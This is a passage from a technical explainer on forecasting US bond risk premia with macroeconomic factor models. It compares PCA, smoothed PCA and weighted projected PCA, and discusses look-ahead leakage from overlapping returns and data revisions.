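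The procedure selected factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the cube of factor 1. The first follows employment and production, the second interest-rate spreads, the third and fourth prices, and the eighth the stock market. With the forward-rate factor in the regression, factor 2 dropped out, because the forward rates already contained its information. These are the adjusted R² values, which include a small deduction for the number of predictors:

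| Predictors | 2-year bond | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-rate factor alone | 31% | 34% | 37% | 34% |
| Macroeconomic factors alone | 26% | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Both, without factor 2 | 44% | 44% | 45% | 42% |

Predicted returns were high when industrial production was weak. Theories in which investors dislike bearing risk in recessions imply this pattern. Including the factors raised the estimated risk premium in the five-year yield by 0.83 percentage points in the 2001 recession, so investors must have expected lower interest rates than the forward rates alone suggested.

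Factor 8 had the third-largest coefficient, although it explains only 2.6% of the panel's variance, against 17.7% for factor 1. By the rough formula used for FRED-MD, its error variance v is 0.503/(132 × 0.026), or about 0.15, seven times that of factor 1. Applying the same formula to each selected factor and weighting by its contribution to the fit implies that perfect factor estimates would have raised the R² for the average bond only from 22% to just under 24%, or to about 26% if correlated errors tripled every v.

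### The out-of-sample results

For the out-of-sample test, Ludvigson and Ng re-estimated the factors and coefficients every month using data up to that month. The table gives relative MSEs. The first two rows compare the macroeconomic factors with the historical average, and the last two show what these factors add to a regression on the forward-rate factor.

| Comparison | Forecasts from | 2-year | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year |
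|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro factors against historical average | 1985 | 0.794 | 0.839 | 0.874 | 0.905 |
| | 1995 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| Macro and forward-rate factors against forward-rate factor | 1985 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| | 1995 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.941 |

A relative MSE of 0.794 corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of 20.6%. The same factors had an in-sample R² of 22%, so they lost very little of their fit out of sample, which is unusual for financial returns.

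Hindsight is part of the explanation, because Ludvigson and Ng estimated the coefficients from past data only but chose the factors using the whole sample to 2003. When they also repeated the selection every month, the relative MSEs rose to between 0.85 and 0.95. The improvement over the historical average was still statistically significant at the 5% level in every case but one. The test period is also short, with over 200 monthly forecasts from 1985 to 2003 but only about 18 separate years.

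### A second set of factor estimates

In a follow-up, *A Factor Analysis of Bond Risk Premia* (2009), Ludvigson and Ng examined whether the result depended on PCA. They extended the data to 2007, with 131 series, and sorted the series into eight blocks such as output, housing and prices. They estimated one factor from each block with a Bayesian method that allows the series to respond to the factor with a lag. The blocks make the factors easy to name, but some blocks are small, such as the stock-market block, which has four series.

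A combination of the eight PCA factors explained 27.9% of the variation in two-year bond returns, while a combination of the eight block factors explained only 15.3%. Ludvigson and Ng attribute the difference to the blocks, which restrict how the estimates can use the panel. But the choice of estimator mattered much less once the forward-rate factor was in the regression. That factor alone explained 30.9%, and adding the PCA factors raised this to 41.9%, compared with 40.1% for the block factors. Most of the extra information in the PCA factors was apparently about interest rates and already supplied by the forward rates.

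Ludvigson and Ng also searched far more widely for predictors, comparing 106,762 regressions built from the factors, their squares, one cube and the forward-rate factor. In one version of the search, they fitted each regression to the first half of the sample and scored it on the second half. The real-activity and stock-market factors kept appearing, which makes it less likely that the original selection was due to chance in a narrow search. The reported fit is still not an out-of-sample result, because they re-estimated the chosen regressions on the full sample.

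The follow-up also gave a formula for the coefficient bias caused by noisy factors, which is the shrinkage derived earlier. In simulations with one factor, 50 series, 500 periods and idiosyncratic noise four times as large as the factor, the estimated bias was −0.242 for a true coefficient of 1. The one-factor formula gives the same shrinkage, since v is 16/50 = 0.32 and v/(1 + v) is 0.242. With 500 series, the bias fell to −0.034. In the bond data, the bias was trivial, and correcting it made the coefficients slightly larger in magnitude.

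### Eleven shared months

Consecutive one-year returns measured monthly share eleven months, as Stock and Watson's twelve-month growth rates did. A forecaster who ignores this overlap lets future information into the regression. Suppose a forecaster at the end of December 1999 wants to predict the return over the next twelve months.

| Return begins | Return ends | Known at the end of December 1999? | Months shared with the target |
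|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | December 1999 | Yes | 0 |
| January 1999 | January 2000 | No | 1 |
| June 1999 | June 2000 | No | 6 |
| November 1999 | November 2000 | No | 11 |

A forecaster in month t can use only returns that began by month t − 12. In December 1999, for example, the last usable pair for the regression matches the predictors of December 1998 with the return that ended in December 1999. Ludvigson and Ng followed this rule. For their first forecast, they matched predictors from January 1964 to December 1983 with returns ending between January 1965 and December 1984, then used the predictors of December 1984 to forecast the return to December 1985.

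The mistake is easy to make in code. If a researcher stores each return under the month in which it begins and trains a model on "all rows before December 1999", the training data include the eleven unfinished returns. The return in the November 1999 row covers eleven of the twelve months that the model is supposed to predict.

The leak can be very large. Even if monthly returns were unpredictable, one-year returns starting a month apart would have a correlation of 11/12, or 0.92, because they share 11 of their 12 months. Predicting one from the other would give an R² of 84%. Hoogteijling (2020), in *Forecasting Bond Risk Premia with Machine Learning*, reports an actual autocorrelation of about 92%.

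The leak affects some methods more than others. A linear regression with a few coefficients fits one line to several hundred months, so eleven extra rows change it only slightly. A regression tree divides past months into groups with similar predictors and forecasts the average return of the group. Interest rates in December usually resemble those in November, so the tree is likely to put the two months in the same group. With the leak, the group's average then includes November's return, which largely overlaps the December return being forecast.

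A milder form of the problem arises when a researcher tunes a model. Machine-learning studies commonly fit a model to one stretch of data and choose its settings, such as the depth of a tree, on the next. If no gap separates the two stretches, the overlap makes the model look more accurate than it is, and the researcher may choose settings that let it fit the data too closely. Hoogteijling left out eleven months between the two stretches and another eleven before the forecast.

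### The machine-learning study and its correction

Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni (2020), in *Bond Risk Premia with Machine Learning*, compared the linear factor approach with penalised regressions, trees and neural networks. They reported strong results for neural networks and for extreme trees, a tree ensemble that picks its split points at random. Adding the macroeconomic panel to the yield curve raised the best network's out-of-sample R² by about 10 percentage points. They took this as evidence against the spanning hypothesis.

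Some of the forecasts had used returns that were not yet complete. In *Corrigendum*, Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) removed the information that was unavailable at the forecast date. The out-of-sample R² fell, but they concluded that the predictability from neural networks remained statistically and economically significant. Tobias Hoogteijling, a co-author of the correction, reports in his thesis that accuracy fell sharply for every method and that the trees no longer had any predictive power. With forward rates as the only predictors, linear regressions and trees now did worse than the historical average, while the networks' R² was positive but small and not always significant. The networks' R² was large only when they also used the macroeconomic panel.

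The correction therefore reversed the result for trees and weakened the result for networks. The remaining evidence depended heavily on the macroeconomic data, which came from a single file downloaded at the end of the sample.

### Data as first published

Besides later revisions, such a file contains figures not yet published at the forecast date. Statistical agencies publish most series a month or two late, so a forecast dated December cannot use December's industrial production. Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2018) repeated bond-return forecasts with the data vintages available at the time. According to Hoogteijling, the macroeconomic variables explained a much smaller share of returns than they did with revised data, and the factor for real activity, the most important one in Ludvigson and Ng's regressions, lost its significance.

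Hoogteijling ran the same comparison for linear regressions, random forests (averages of many trees) and neural networks. All three used forward rates and 128 FRED-MD series to forecast returns from 1990 to 2018. Vintages exist only from August 1999, so for earlier dates he used the August 1999 file and allowed for the publication delay. The table shows the out-of-sample R².

| Method | Macro data | 2-year | 3-year | 5-year | 7-year | 10-year |
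|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Revised | −46.0% | −36.8% | −7.9% | −7.5% | −1.6% |
| | Vintage | −39.4% | −24.4% | −7.9% | −6.2% | 1.7% |
| Random forest | Revised | −20.7% | −19.9% | −19.3% | −20.3% | −18.7% |
| | Vintage | −22.7% | −19.4% | −16.2% | −13.9% | −8.7% |
| Neural network | Revised | 2.0% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.3% | 20.9% |
| | Vintage | −13.2% | −1.5% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 17.1% |

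For the neural network, vintage data lowered the R² at every maturity, by 15 points for the two-year bond and 4 for the ten-year bond. Most of the gain at long maturities was real, but at short maturities it depended on information that wasn't available when the forecasts would have been made. Hoogteijling warns against reading much into differences between negative R² values, since a forecaster could improve any of those forecasts by moving them towards the historical average.

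The linear regression, which is close to Ludvigson and Ng's method, had an MSE 46% higher than the historical average's for the two-year bond, even with revised data. Data revisions therefore cannot explain the failure, which has more to do with the forward rates, the other predictors in the regression.

### Persistent predictors in a short sample

Yields and forward rates change slowly. They rose until the early 1980s and then drifted down for more than three decades. Bauer and Hamilton (2015), in *Robust Bond Risk Premia*, argue that this persistence makes the usual tests of the spanning hypothesis unreliable. These tests regress the return on a summary of the yield curve and the proposed new variables. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients on the new variables are zero.

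The problem arises because the predictors are persistent and those that summarise the yield curve are correlated with past returns. When yields fall unexpectedly, bond returns are high and the following months' yields are low, so each surprise in the return also affects later values of the predictors. In a sample of a few decades, this makes the conventional standard errors too small, and a variable with no predictive power can appear significant. Bauer and Hamilton designed a bootstrap that simulates data in which the spanning hypothesis is true, and used it to measure how often the tests wrongly reject that hypothesis.

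Bauer and Hamilton re-examined six studies, including Ludvigson and Ng's. In the September 2015 version of their paper, they concluded that only the level and slope of the yield curve were robust predictors of returns. In the December 2016 version, they called most of the rejections of the spanning hypothesis spurious. By May 2017 they had moderated their conclusion, saying that the evidence against the hypothesis was much weaker than it had first appeared.

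Overlapping returns can raise the R² even without a leak. With 480 independent monthly observations, a useless predictor would have an expected R² of about 0.2%. With one-year returns and a predictor that barely changes within a year, the expected R² is twelve times as large, or 2.5%. Five such predictors would add about 12 points by chance, close to the 13 points that the macroeconomic factors added for the two-year bond.

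But Ludvigson and Ng's factors are less persistent than that. The most persistent has a monthly autocorrelation of 0.77, so its expected R² would be about 1.1% even if it had no predictive power, and the five terms together would add at most about three percentage points. Chance overlap of this kind is therefore too small to explain the whole gain. However, the calculation leaves out the link between yields and past returns, which is central to Bauer and Hamilton's argument, and ignores that Ludvigson and Ng picked the factors that fitted best.

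Ludvigson and Ng had run their own bootstrap, simulating 10,000 data sets in which returns were unpredictable and re-estimating the factors each time. They found more predictability in the actual data than sampling error could explain. This is evidence against the expectations hypothesis, but it does not answer Bauer and Hamilton, because the spanning hypothesis allows the yield curve to predict returns and requires only that macroeconomic variables add nothing to its forecasts. Ludvigson and Ng also simulated the forward-rate factor from its own past values, apparently without tying it to the simulated returns, which would remove the correlation that causes the problem.

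Ludvigson and Ng's out-of-sample results answer the objection better, since a variable that seems significant only because its standard error is too small would not be expected to reduce later forecast errors. However, those results used revised data.

### Changes in yields instead of levels

Forecasters remove the trends from macroeconomic series before estimating factors, but in studies of bond returns they have usually left yields and forward rates in levels. Hoogteijling, Martens and van der Wel (2022), in *Forecasting Bond Risk Premia using Stationary Yield Factors*, applied PCA to one-year changes in yields instead. The first three components correspond to changes in the level, slope and curvature of the yield curve.

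In the full sample, 1971–2018, the components of yield levels fitted returns better than the components of yield changes, with an R² of 20% against 9% for the ten-year bond. Out of sample, from 1990, the components of yield changes did better, with R² values ranging from 14.4% for the ten-year bond to 20.4% for the four-year bond. The components of yield levels and Cochrane and Piazzesi's forward-rate factor had large negative out-of-sample R² values at every maturity.

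Hoogteijling shows how forecasts based on the levels of forward rates fail. A regression fitted to data from the 1970s and 1980s associates certain forward rates with certain returns. As rates drift below the range of that period, its forecasts for the two-year bond are almost always below the actual average return. The data used to fit the model cover only one long rise in rates and part of one long fall, which is very little evidence, however many months they span.

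The better yield predictors are also a harder benchmark for the macroeconomic factors to beat. A benchmark that does worse than the historical average is easy to improve on, so Ludvigson and Ng's comparison with the forward-rate factor may be a poor guide to later decades. Hoogteijling and colleagues used the components of yield changes as the benchmark and found that vintage macroeconomic data improved the forecasts significantly only for seven- and ten-year bonds, and revised data only for the ten-year bond. The regressions mostly selected the second and third macroeconomic factors, which follow interest rates and prices. Several of those series are known immediately, so using vintages makes less difference. Real activity, which is central to Ludvigson and Ng's account, contributed little.

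Linear regression also beat neural networks at most maturities when the forecasts used changes instead of levels. The networks had handled trending predictors better, which seems to explain much of their earlier lead.

### What the forecasts are worth to an investor

A lower MSE helps an investor only if it leads to better decisions. Take an investor who likes a high average return and dislikes variance, with risk aversion γ. The best position in the bond is the forecast excess return divided by γ times the variance of the forecast error. If the model is correct, the strategy is worth

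(S² + R²) / (2γ(1 − R²))

a year, where S is the bond's average excess return divided by its standard deviation. This is the certainty equivalent, the riskless extra return that the investor would accept in exchange for the strategy. With S = 0.3 and γ = 5, it is 0.9% a year without any forecasting ability and 3.6% with an R² of 20%.

Gains that large should be easy to see, so their absence would cast doubt on the forecasts. Daniel Thornton and Giorgio Valente looked for them in 2012 but found that better forecasts did not necessarily raise an investor's utility. One reason is that the formula assumes extreme positions. If the bond's excess return has a standard deviation of 5%, the investor in the example would hold 1.5 times total wealth in the bond on average, with swings of more than twice total wealth in either direction. A badly wrong forecast in a month with an extreme position would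 lose the investor a lot of money, and limits on borrowing would remove much of the gain.

The variance in the denominator also matters, because an investor should take smaller positions when returns are volatile. The MSE counts errors of the same size equally in calm and turbulent years. Gargano, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2019) allowed volatility to change over time and found that forecasts combining forward rates with Ludvigson and Ng's macroeconomic factor raised risk-adjusted returns, a more favourable conclusion than Thornton and Valente's.

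Feng, Fulop and Li (2020) used real-time macroeconomic data and found only minor predictive power, with both linear and machine-learning methods, and no gain for a mean-variance investor. But as Hoogteijling points out, they used only 56 macroeconomic variables and excluded yields and all other financial series, so their result does not show whether macroeconomic data improve forecasts based on the yield curve.

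His own trading rule avoids extreme positions by scaling each forecast. He subtracts the model's average past forecast from the current one, divides by the standard deviation of its past forecasts, and adds the result to a normal position of one. A forecast one standard deviation above average doubles the holding of the long bond, and one equally far below average reduces it to zero. Because the average holding stays at one, higher returns cannot come simply from owning more long bonds. With changes in forward rates and vintage macroeconomic data as predictors, the linear strategies earned more for their risk than the machine-learning strategies did. The linear strategies also earned a significant return beyond what the machine-learning strategies explained, but the reverse was not true.

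## Fan, Ke and Liao's test of more accurate factors

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. A smaller panel, for instance, changes what the factors represent as well as how much noise they contain. Fan, Ke and Liao (2018), in *Augmented Factor Models with Applications to Validating Market Risk Factors*, changed only how they estimated the factors and kept the panel, target and forecasting equation fixed. They forecast excess returns on US government bonds. Replacing PCA with their own method, smoothed PCA, raised the out-of-sample R² for two-year bonds from 23% to 38%.

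### Smoothed PCA step by step

Smoothed PCA needs a few covariates, which are observed variables related to the latent factors. For a macroeconomic panel they might be total employment, inflation and GDP. Write c_t for the covariates in month t. The method treats each factor as the sum of two parts:

F_t = g(c_t) + γ_t

The covariates predict the first part, g(c_t), and γ_t is the rest. The function g can be curved. The estimation has three steps:

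1. Regress each series in the panel on J functions of the covariates, such as powers or sine waves, and keep the fitted values.
2. Apply PCA to the fitted values. The leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix give the estimated loadings λ̂_i.
3. Go back to the original data and compute the factors as F̂_t = (1/N) Σ_i λ̂_i x_it.

The last step is the same as in ordinary PCA, so the two methods differ only in the weights they put on the series.

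The regressions in the first step use the Huber loss instead of squared errors. If z is a residual divided by a chosen threshold, its loss is z² when z lies between −1 and 1, and 2|z| − 1 otherwise. A residual ten times the threshold therefore adds 19 to the total loss instead of 100, so one extreme month cannot move the fitted values far. This causes a bias when the errors are skewed, so Fan and colleagues let the threshold grow with the sample, in proportion to √(T/log(NJ)), to make the bias vanish in large samples. They choose the constant of proportionality and J by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest. They also report a simpler version that uses ordinary least squares.

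### Why the fitted values are cleaner

The covariance matrix of the panel is

cov(x_t) = Λ cov(F_t) Λ' + Σ_e

Ordinary PCA uses the eigenvectors of this whole matrix, so the idiosyncratic part Σ_e distorts the estimated loadings. If the covariates are unrelated to the idiosyncratic errors, the expected value of x_t given the covariates is Λg(c_t). The covariance matrix of the fitted values is then, in a long enough sample,

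Λ cov(g(c_t)) Λ'

The covariance of the fitted values no longer contains Σ_e, so PCA on the fitted values recovers the loadings, up to rotation, even when N is small. Ordinary PCA needs a large N to make Σ_e unimportant.

In the earlier example with 40 series, PCA gave too much weight to the 30 series that shared one error, and the factor-error variance v was 0.72. Because all 40 series have the same loading, any covariate that is related to the factor and unrelated to the shared error would give them the same fitted values. Smoothed PCA would then weight them equally, and v would fall to 0.57. The best possible weights give 0.09, but correct loadings are not enough to reach that figure because the 30 series still get three-quarters of the weight.

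Smoothed PCA can remove only the part of the factor error that comes from poorly estimated loadings, so idiosyncratic errors in the month of the forecast still affect the factor estimate. Once the loadings are given, Barigozzi and colleagues' formulas for the factor error apply regardless of how the loadings were estimated.

The covariates also have to explain every factor at least partly. If they are unrelated to a factor, the fitted values don't contain it and PCA cannot find it there. Linear regressions therefore need at least as many covariates as factors, though several different nonlinear functions of a single covariate can be enough.

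A simpler approach would be to add the covariates to the panel as extra series and run ordinary PCA on the combined panel. Adding eight series to 131 would hardly change the components, however informative the eight were, and Fan and colleagues note that this approach does not improve the rate of convergence.

### Strong, mild and weak covariates

How much smoothing helps depends on χ, the variance that the covariates explain in the combination of factors they explain least well. The table shows how fast the average squared errors shrink, omitting constants and assuming that g is smooth enough for its approximation error to be negligible. In the second row, s is the variance of the unexplained part γ_t.

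| Method and covariates | Error in the loadings | Error in the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 1/T + 1/N | 1/T + 1/N |
| Smoothed PCA, strong covariates (s close to zero) | 1/T | s/T + 1/N + (log N/T)² |
| Smoothed PCA, mild covariates | 1/(χT) | 1/(χT) + 1/N |
| Smoothed PCA, weak covariates (N much smaller than T, χ shrinking faster than N/T) | 1/(χT) | 1/(χT) |

With strong covariates, smoothed PCA's estimated loadings converge faster than PCA's if there are far more months than series, and its estimated factors converge faster if there are far more series than months. With mild covariates, the loadings can still improve when there are few series relative to months, but the factors converge at the same rate as PCA's, so any gain in their accuracy comes only from a smaller constant in the error. With weak covariates, smoothed PCA estimates both loadings and factors less accurately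 than PCA, because its first step discards most of the panel's information about the factors.

The bond test below uses 131 series and 240 months, so 1/N is 0.0076 and 1/T is 0.0042. Smoothing leaves the larger term, 1/N, in place. Based on the rates alone, the loadings improve only if χ is above 0.35, which means the covariates would have to explain more than a third of the variance of every factor. The constants omitted from the rates could raise or lower that threshold considerably.

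The strong case may be rare in practice. Fan and colleagues tested whether well-known observed factors fully explain the latent factors in the returns of S&P 500 companies. They used the three- and five-factor models of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, and the five-factor model with nine sector funds added. In daily data for 2005–2013, they rejected the hypothesis of full explanation in every window. In monthly data they rejected it most of the time, except in the early 1980s and the 1990s.

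The proofs assume that observations are independent over time, because the Huber loss makes dependence hard to handle mathematically. Monthly economic data are not independent, but in simulations with persistent factors and covariates, smoothed PCA kept about the same advantage in accuracy.

### Accuracy and forecasts in the same simulation

Fan and colleagues simulated 40 series over 100 periods with five factors, and measured how accurate the factors and the forecasts were. The covariates explained 91%, 50% or 9% of the factors' variance. The idiosyncratic errors had a variance of one and were either normal or log-normal, a skewed distribution with occasional extreme values. The next period's target was a weighted sum of the five factors plus normal noise with a variance of one. They made 50 rolling-window forecasts for each of 200 simulated data sets, always with the same linear regression.

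Fan, Ke and Liao compared the estimated factors with the true ones using canonical correlations, because rotation prevents matching them one to one. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any combination of the estimated factors can have with any combination of the true ones. The second is the highest among combinations uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The table gives the median of the five correlations and the forecast MSE relative to PCA's, for the design in which the factors depend linearly on the covariates.

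| Errors | Covariates | Accuracy: PCA | Accuracy: smoothed PCA | Accuracy: least-squares version | Relative MSE: smoothed PCA | Relative MSE: least-squares version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Strong | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Normal | Mild | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Normal | Weak | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Heavy-tailed | Strong | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
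| Heavy-tailed | Mild | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Heavy-tailed | Weak | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The forecasts became more accurate in the cases where the factors did. With normal errors and weak covariates, the accuracy of both changed little. In a larger simulation with 60 series and 150 periods, weak covariates made the factors slightly less accurate than PCA's (0.81 against 0.83), as the theory predicts.

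In the rows for heavy tails, smoothed PCA cut the MSE by 45% even when the covariates explained only 9% of the factors' variance. Covariates that weak carry little information, so most of this gain must come from protection against outliers. Even the least-squares version dilutes an extreme value, because each fitted value depends on all 100 periods, and the Huber loss limits the extreme value's influence further. A fairer comparison would have used PCA on data with the outliers removed, as Stock and Watson did in 2002. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain under heavy tails requires covariates.

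Handling outliers better seems to improve forecasts of real data. *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (2025) forecasts 108 FRED-MD series one month ahead from rolling windows of 120 months, without removing any extreme values by hand. On a test that can detect an advantage confined to part of the period, the robust method had a significant advantage for 54 series and the standard method for three, with no significant difference for the rest. The robust treatment covers the vector autoregression as well as the factors, so the improvement may not come entirely from the factors.

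The sizes of the gains in Fan and colleagues' simulation are harder to trust than their direction. With 40 series, five uncorrelated factors, and loadings and errors that all have a variance of one, v should be about 0.03 if the loadings are known, which gives a correlation of about 0.99 between a true factor and its estimate. Estimating the loadings from 100 periods should lower the correlation only slightly. But the published figure for PCA is 0.74 even with weak covariates, when the factors are almost uncorrelated. This implies a v of about 0.8, nearly thirty times as large. Something in the simulation apparently made the factors much harder to estimate by PCA than the stated settings suggest, which would have left more room for improvement than a forecaster with such a panel would normally have.

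### The bond test

For the test on real data, Fan and colleagues estimated the factors from Ludvigson and Ng's updated panel of 131 monthly macroeconomic series, for January 1964 to December 2003. The covariates were eight aggregate series, including forward rates, employment and inflation. Each forecast used the previous 240 months of data, and the 240 forecasts ran from January 1984 to December 2003.

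They tried two forecasting equations, the usual linear regression and a multi-index model, which forms two or three combinations of the factors and fits a smooth curve to each. They chose these combinations with sliced inverse regression, which groups past months by return and finds combinations of factors whose averages differ between the groups. The table shows the out-of-sample R².

| Forecasting equation | Factor estimator | 2-year | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year |
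|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, factors only | PCA | 23.0% | 20.7% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| | Smoothed PCA, least squares | 37.4% | 33.4% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| | Smoothed PCA | 38.0% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 22.9% |
| Linear, factors and covariates | PCA | 23.9% | 21.4% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| | Smoothed PCA | 37.7% | 32.4% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| Multi-index, factors only | PCA | 30.1% | 25.5% | 23.2% | 21.3% |
| | Smoothed PCA | 44.6% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 37.3% |

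In the linear model, smoothed PCA reduced the MSE for two-year bonds by 19% and for five-year bonds by 8%. Changing the estimator improved the forecasts about twice as much as making the PCA forecast nonlinear did. Fan and colleagues call the gain significant but give no standard errors, and the forecasts cover only twenty years.

Outliers had little to do with the linear results. The least-squares version did almost as well as the robust one, even though 43 of the panel's 131 series have an excess kurtosis above 6, so they take extreme values far more often than a normally distributed variable would. The robust version had a clear advantage only in the multi-index model, where its R² for two-year bonds was 44.6%, compared with 41.2% for the least-squares version.

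### What "one month ahead" means here

Fan and colleagues describe their 44.6% as much higher than the roughly 21% that Ludvigson and Ng obtained for two-year bonds. Ludvigson and Ng forecast a year ahead. Fan and colleagues describe their own forecasts as one month ahead, although each return still covers a year. The step from t to t + 1 is a year in their definition of the return but a month in their forecasting exercise. Their forecasts can be read in two ways, which differ as follows for a forecast made at the end of December 1999.

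- The target is the return from January 1999 to January 2000. Eleven of its twelve months are already over, so the task is much easier than Ludvigson and Ng's. Simply repeating the previous month's annual return would give an R² of over 80%, and 44.6% would be a poor result.
- The target is the return from December 1999 to December 2000, as in Ludvigson and Ng's exercise. The 240 months used for estimation would then include eleven returns that were not yet complete, unless Fan and colleagues left them out, and they do not mention doing so.

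The paper does not settle which reading is right. PCA's 23.0% is close to Ludvigson and Ng's figure, which fits the second reading better. If the second reading is right, the leak probably had little effect on the linear results. The multi-index model is more vulnerable to the leak because, like a regression tree, it relies most on months that resemble the current one.

*Bayesian Factor-adjusted Sparse Regression* (2019) has the same ambiguity, because it defines the return over one "period" from purchase to sale. It forecasts the same bond returns for 1964–2003 from the previous month's macroeconomic variables, and its rival methods include a regression on eight principal components. Its data also look different from Ludvigson and Ng's, since the first component explains 55.9% of the variance, against 17.7% in their panel. Its R² values are therefore not comparable with theirs either.

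The comparison between PCA and smoothed PCA is more reliable than the comparison with Ludvigson and Ng, because both estimators were tested on the same target with the same possible leak. It could still be biased if the covariates make the factors more persistent, because neighbouring months would then look more alike and a model could more easily exploit the overlap between their returns.

### Less noise or different factors?

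Less noisy factors probably do not explain the whole 15-point gain for two-year bonds. In the one-factor example, R² is the attainable value divided by 1 + v, so even if smoothed PCA measured the factor perfectly, PCA's v would have to be 38/23 − 1, or 0.65, to account for the gain. The required v is higher still because smoothed PCA leaves each month's idiosyncratic errors in the factors. The earlier rough estimates of v for Ludvigson and Ng's factors were about 0.15 at most, and tripling them to allow for correlated errors gives at most about 0.45.

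The more likely explanation is that smoothed PCA found different factors. Suppose that factor A explains 20% of the panel's variance and factor B explains 10%. PCA finds A first. If the covariates explain a tenth of A and four-fifths of B, the fitted values retain 2% of the panel's variance from A and 8% from B, so smoothed PCA finds B first. A forecaster who keeps only one component then gets B instead of A, which is a better predictor if B is the factor that moves bond returns. The choice of covariates thus affects which factors the method finds first. The effect disappears if the forecaster keeps both components, because the two methods then estimate the same pair of factors up to rotation. But macroeconomic panels may contain more factors than forecasters usually keep. Armah and Swanson, for example, estimated that theirs had 13.

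Fan and colleagues' own evidence on this point comes from adding the covariates directly to the forecasting equation. The R² for two-year bonds with PCA factors rose only from 23.0% to 23.9%. They conclude that the covariates are more valuable for estimating the factors than as predictors. This does count against the simplest form of steering, in which the covariates themselves predict returns and the smoothed factors merely carry their information. But the test is harsh, because error in eight extra coefficients estimated from 240 months would alone lower the R² by about 2.6 points, and by more with overlapping returns. The covariates may have contributed several points that this error then cancelled.

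A forecaster could separate the two explanations by using more components in PCA. If the useful factors were already in the panel and PCA ranked them too low, the gap should close. Another check would be to use a method that reduces noise without covariates, and Choi's study of the same market includes such a method.

### Choi's weighted version

*Feasible Weighted Projected Principal Component Analysis for Factor Models* (Choi, 2022) combines two improvements. It projects the series on covariates, which is essentially the least-squares version of smoothed PCA, and it weights them by the inverse covariance matrix of their idiosyncratic errors, so that series that are noisy or repeat one another count for less. Boivin and Ng could not compute these optimal weights because their estimated matrix had no inverse. Choi obtains a matrix that has one by shrinking every covariance towards zero and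 setting the small ones to exactly zero, with the strength of both steps chosen by cross-validation. The method assumes that most pairs of series have nearly unrelated errors, so it would not suit a panel like the example above, in which 30 series share one error.

The estimation has two rounds. The first applies projected PCA and uses the residuals to estimate the covariance matrix. The second reweights the data with the inverse of that matrix and repeats the projected PCA. Choi also tested each improvement separately, so the study has four estimators, all used in the same linear forecasting equation.

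The simulated panel had three factors and strongly correlated errors. Accuracy in the next table is the smallest canonical correlation, so it describes the worst-estimated combination of factors. The results are for 100 series over 240 periods, with forecasts 12 periods ahead. The covariates explained 75% of the factors' variance in the strong case and 25% in the weak case.

| Factor estimator | Accuracy, strong covariates | Relative MSE, strong | Accuracy, weak covariates | Relative MSE, weak |
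|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.13 | 1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Weighted PCA | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Projected PCA | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Weighted projected PCA | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The full method estimated nearly perfectly one combination of the factors that PCA almost completely missed, and it reduced the forecast MSE by 15%. With strong covariates, projected PCA estimated the worst-estimated combination more accurately than weighted PCA did, but weighted PCA forecast better. Weighting alone produced most of the improvement in the forecasts.

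The opposite happened for bonds. Choi forecast returns twelve months ahead for 1984–2016, using 130 macroeconomic series, eight factors and 240-month rolling windows. The four covariates were GDP, consumer prices, employment and Cochrane and Piazzesi's forward-rate factor. The table shows the out-of-sample R² with the factors alone and with the forward-rate factor added to the regression.

| Factor estimator | 2-year, factors alone | 5-year, factors alone | 2-year, with forward-rate factor | 5-year, with forward-rate factor |
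|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.9% | 9.7% | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Weighted PCA | 1.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| Projected PCA | 15.9% | 20.6% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Weighted projected PCA | 21.4% | 26.0% | 39.3% | 40.4% |

With the factors alone, the full method cut the two-year MSE by 21% compared with PCA, close to the 19% in Fan and colleagues' linear test. Weighting alone, which reduces noise without using covariates, added 0.1 percentage points, and projection alone added 15.

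Most of those 15 points came from the forward-rate factor. When the regression included it directly, projection improved the two-year forecast by only 2.5 points, and the full method did no better. Even PCA then had a higher R² than any of the estimators achieved with estimated factors alone. This contradicts Fan and colleagues' conclusion, since here one covariate helped much more as a predictor than as a guide for estimating factors. Part of the difference may be that Choi added a single combination of forward rates, which requires only one coefficient, while Fan and colleagues added eight separate variables.

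The full-sample results also suggest that noise was a minor problem. Noisy factors should lower the fit both within and outside the sample. For two-year bonds, the adjusted R² within the sample was 15.5% with PCA factors and 19.5% with weighted projected factors, a gap of four percentage points. Outside the sample, the gap was over 20 points. The shorter windows make the loadings less precise, but they also make unstable coefficients more damaging. Unstable coefficients seem the more likely reason that PCA's R² fell from 15.5% within the sample to 0.9% outside it.

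Some improvement remained even with the forward-rate factor included. The full method lowered the MSE by 4% for two-year bonds and by 6–9% for longer ones. For five-year bonds the difference was greatest in recessions, when the R² was −9.8% with PCA factors and 14.2% with weighted projected ones. In expansions the corresponding figures were 39.7% and 43.1%. The recession comparison depends on only three episodes, the US recessions between 1984 and 2016. The remaining gain could come from less noise or from the other three covariates. Weighting alone accounts for about one point at most, which is consistent with the small gains that the factor-error formulas allow.

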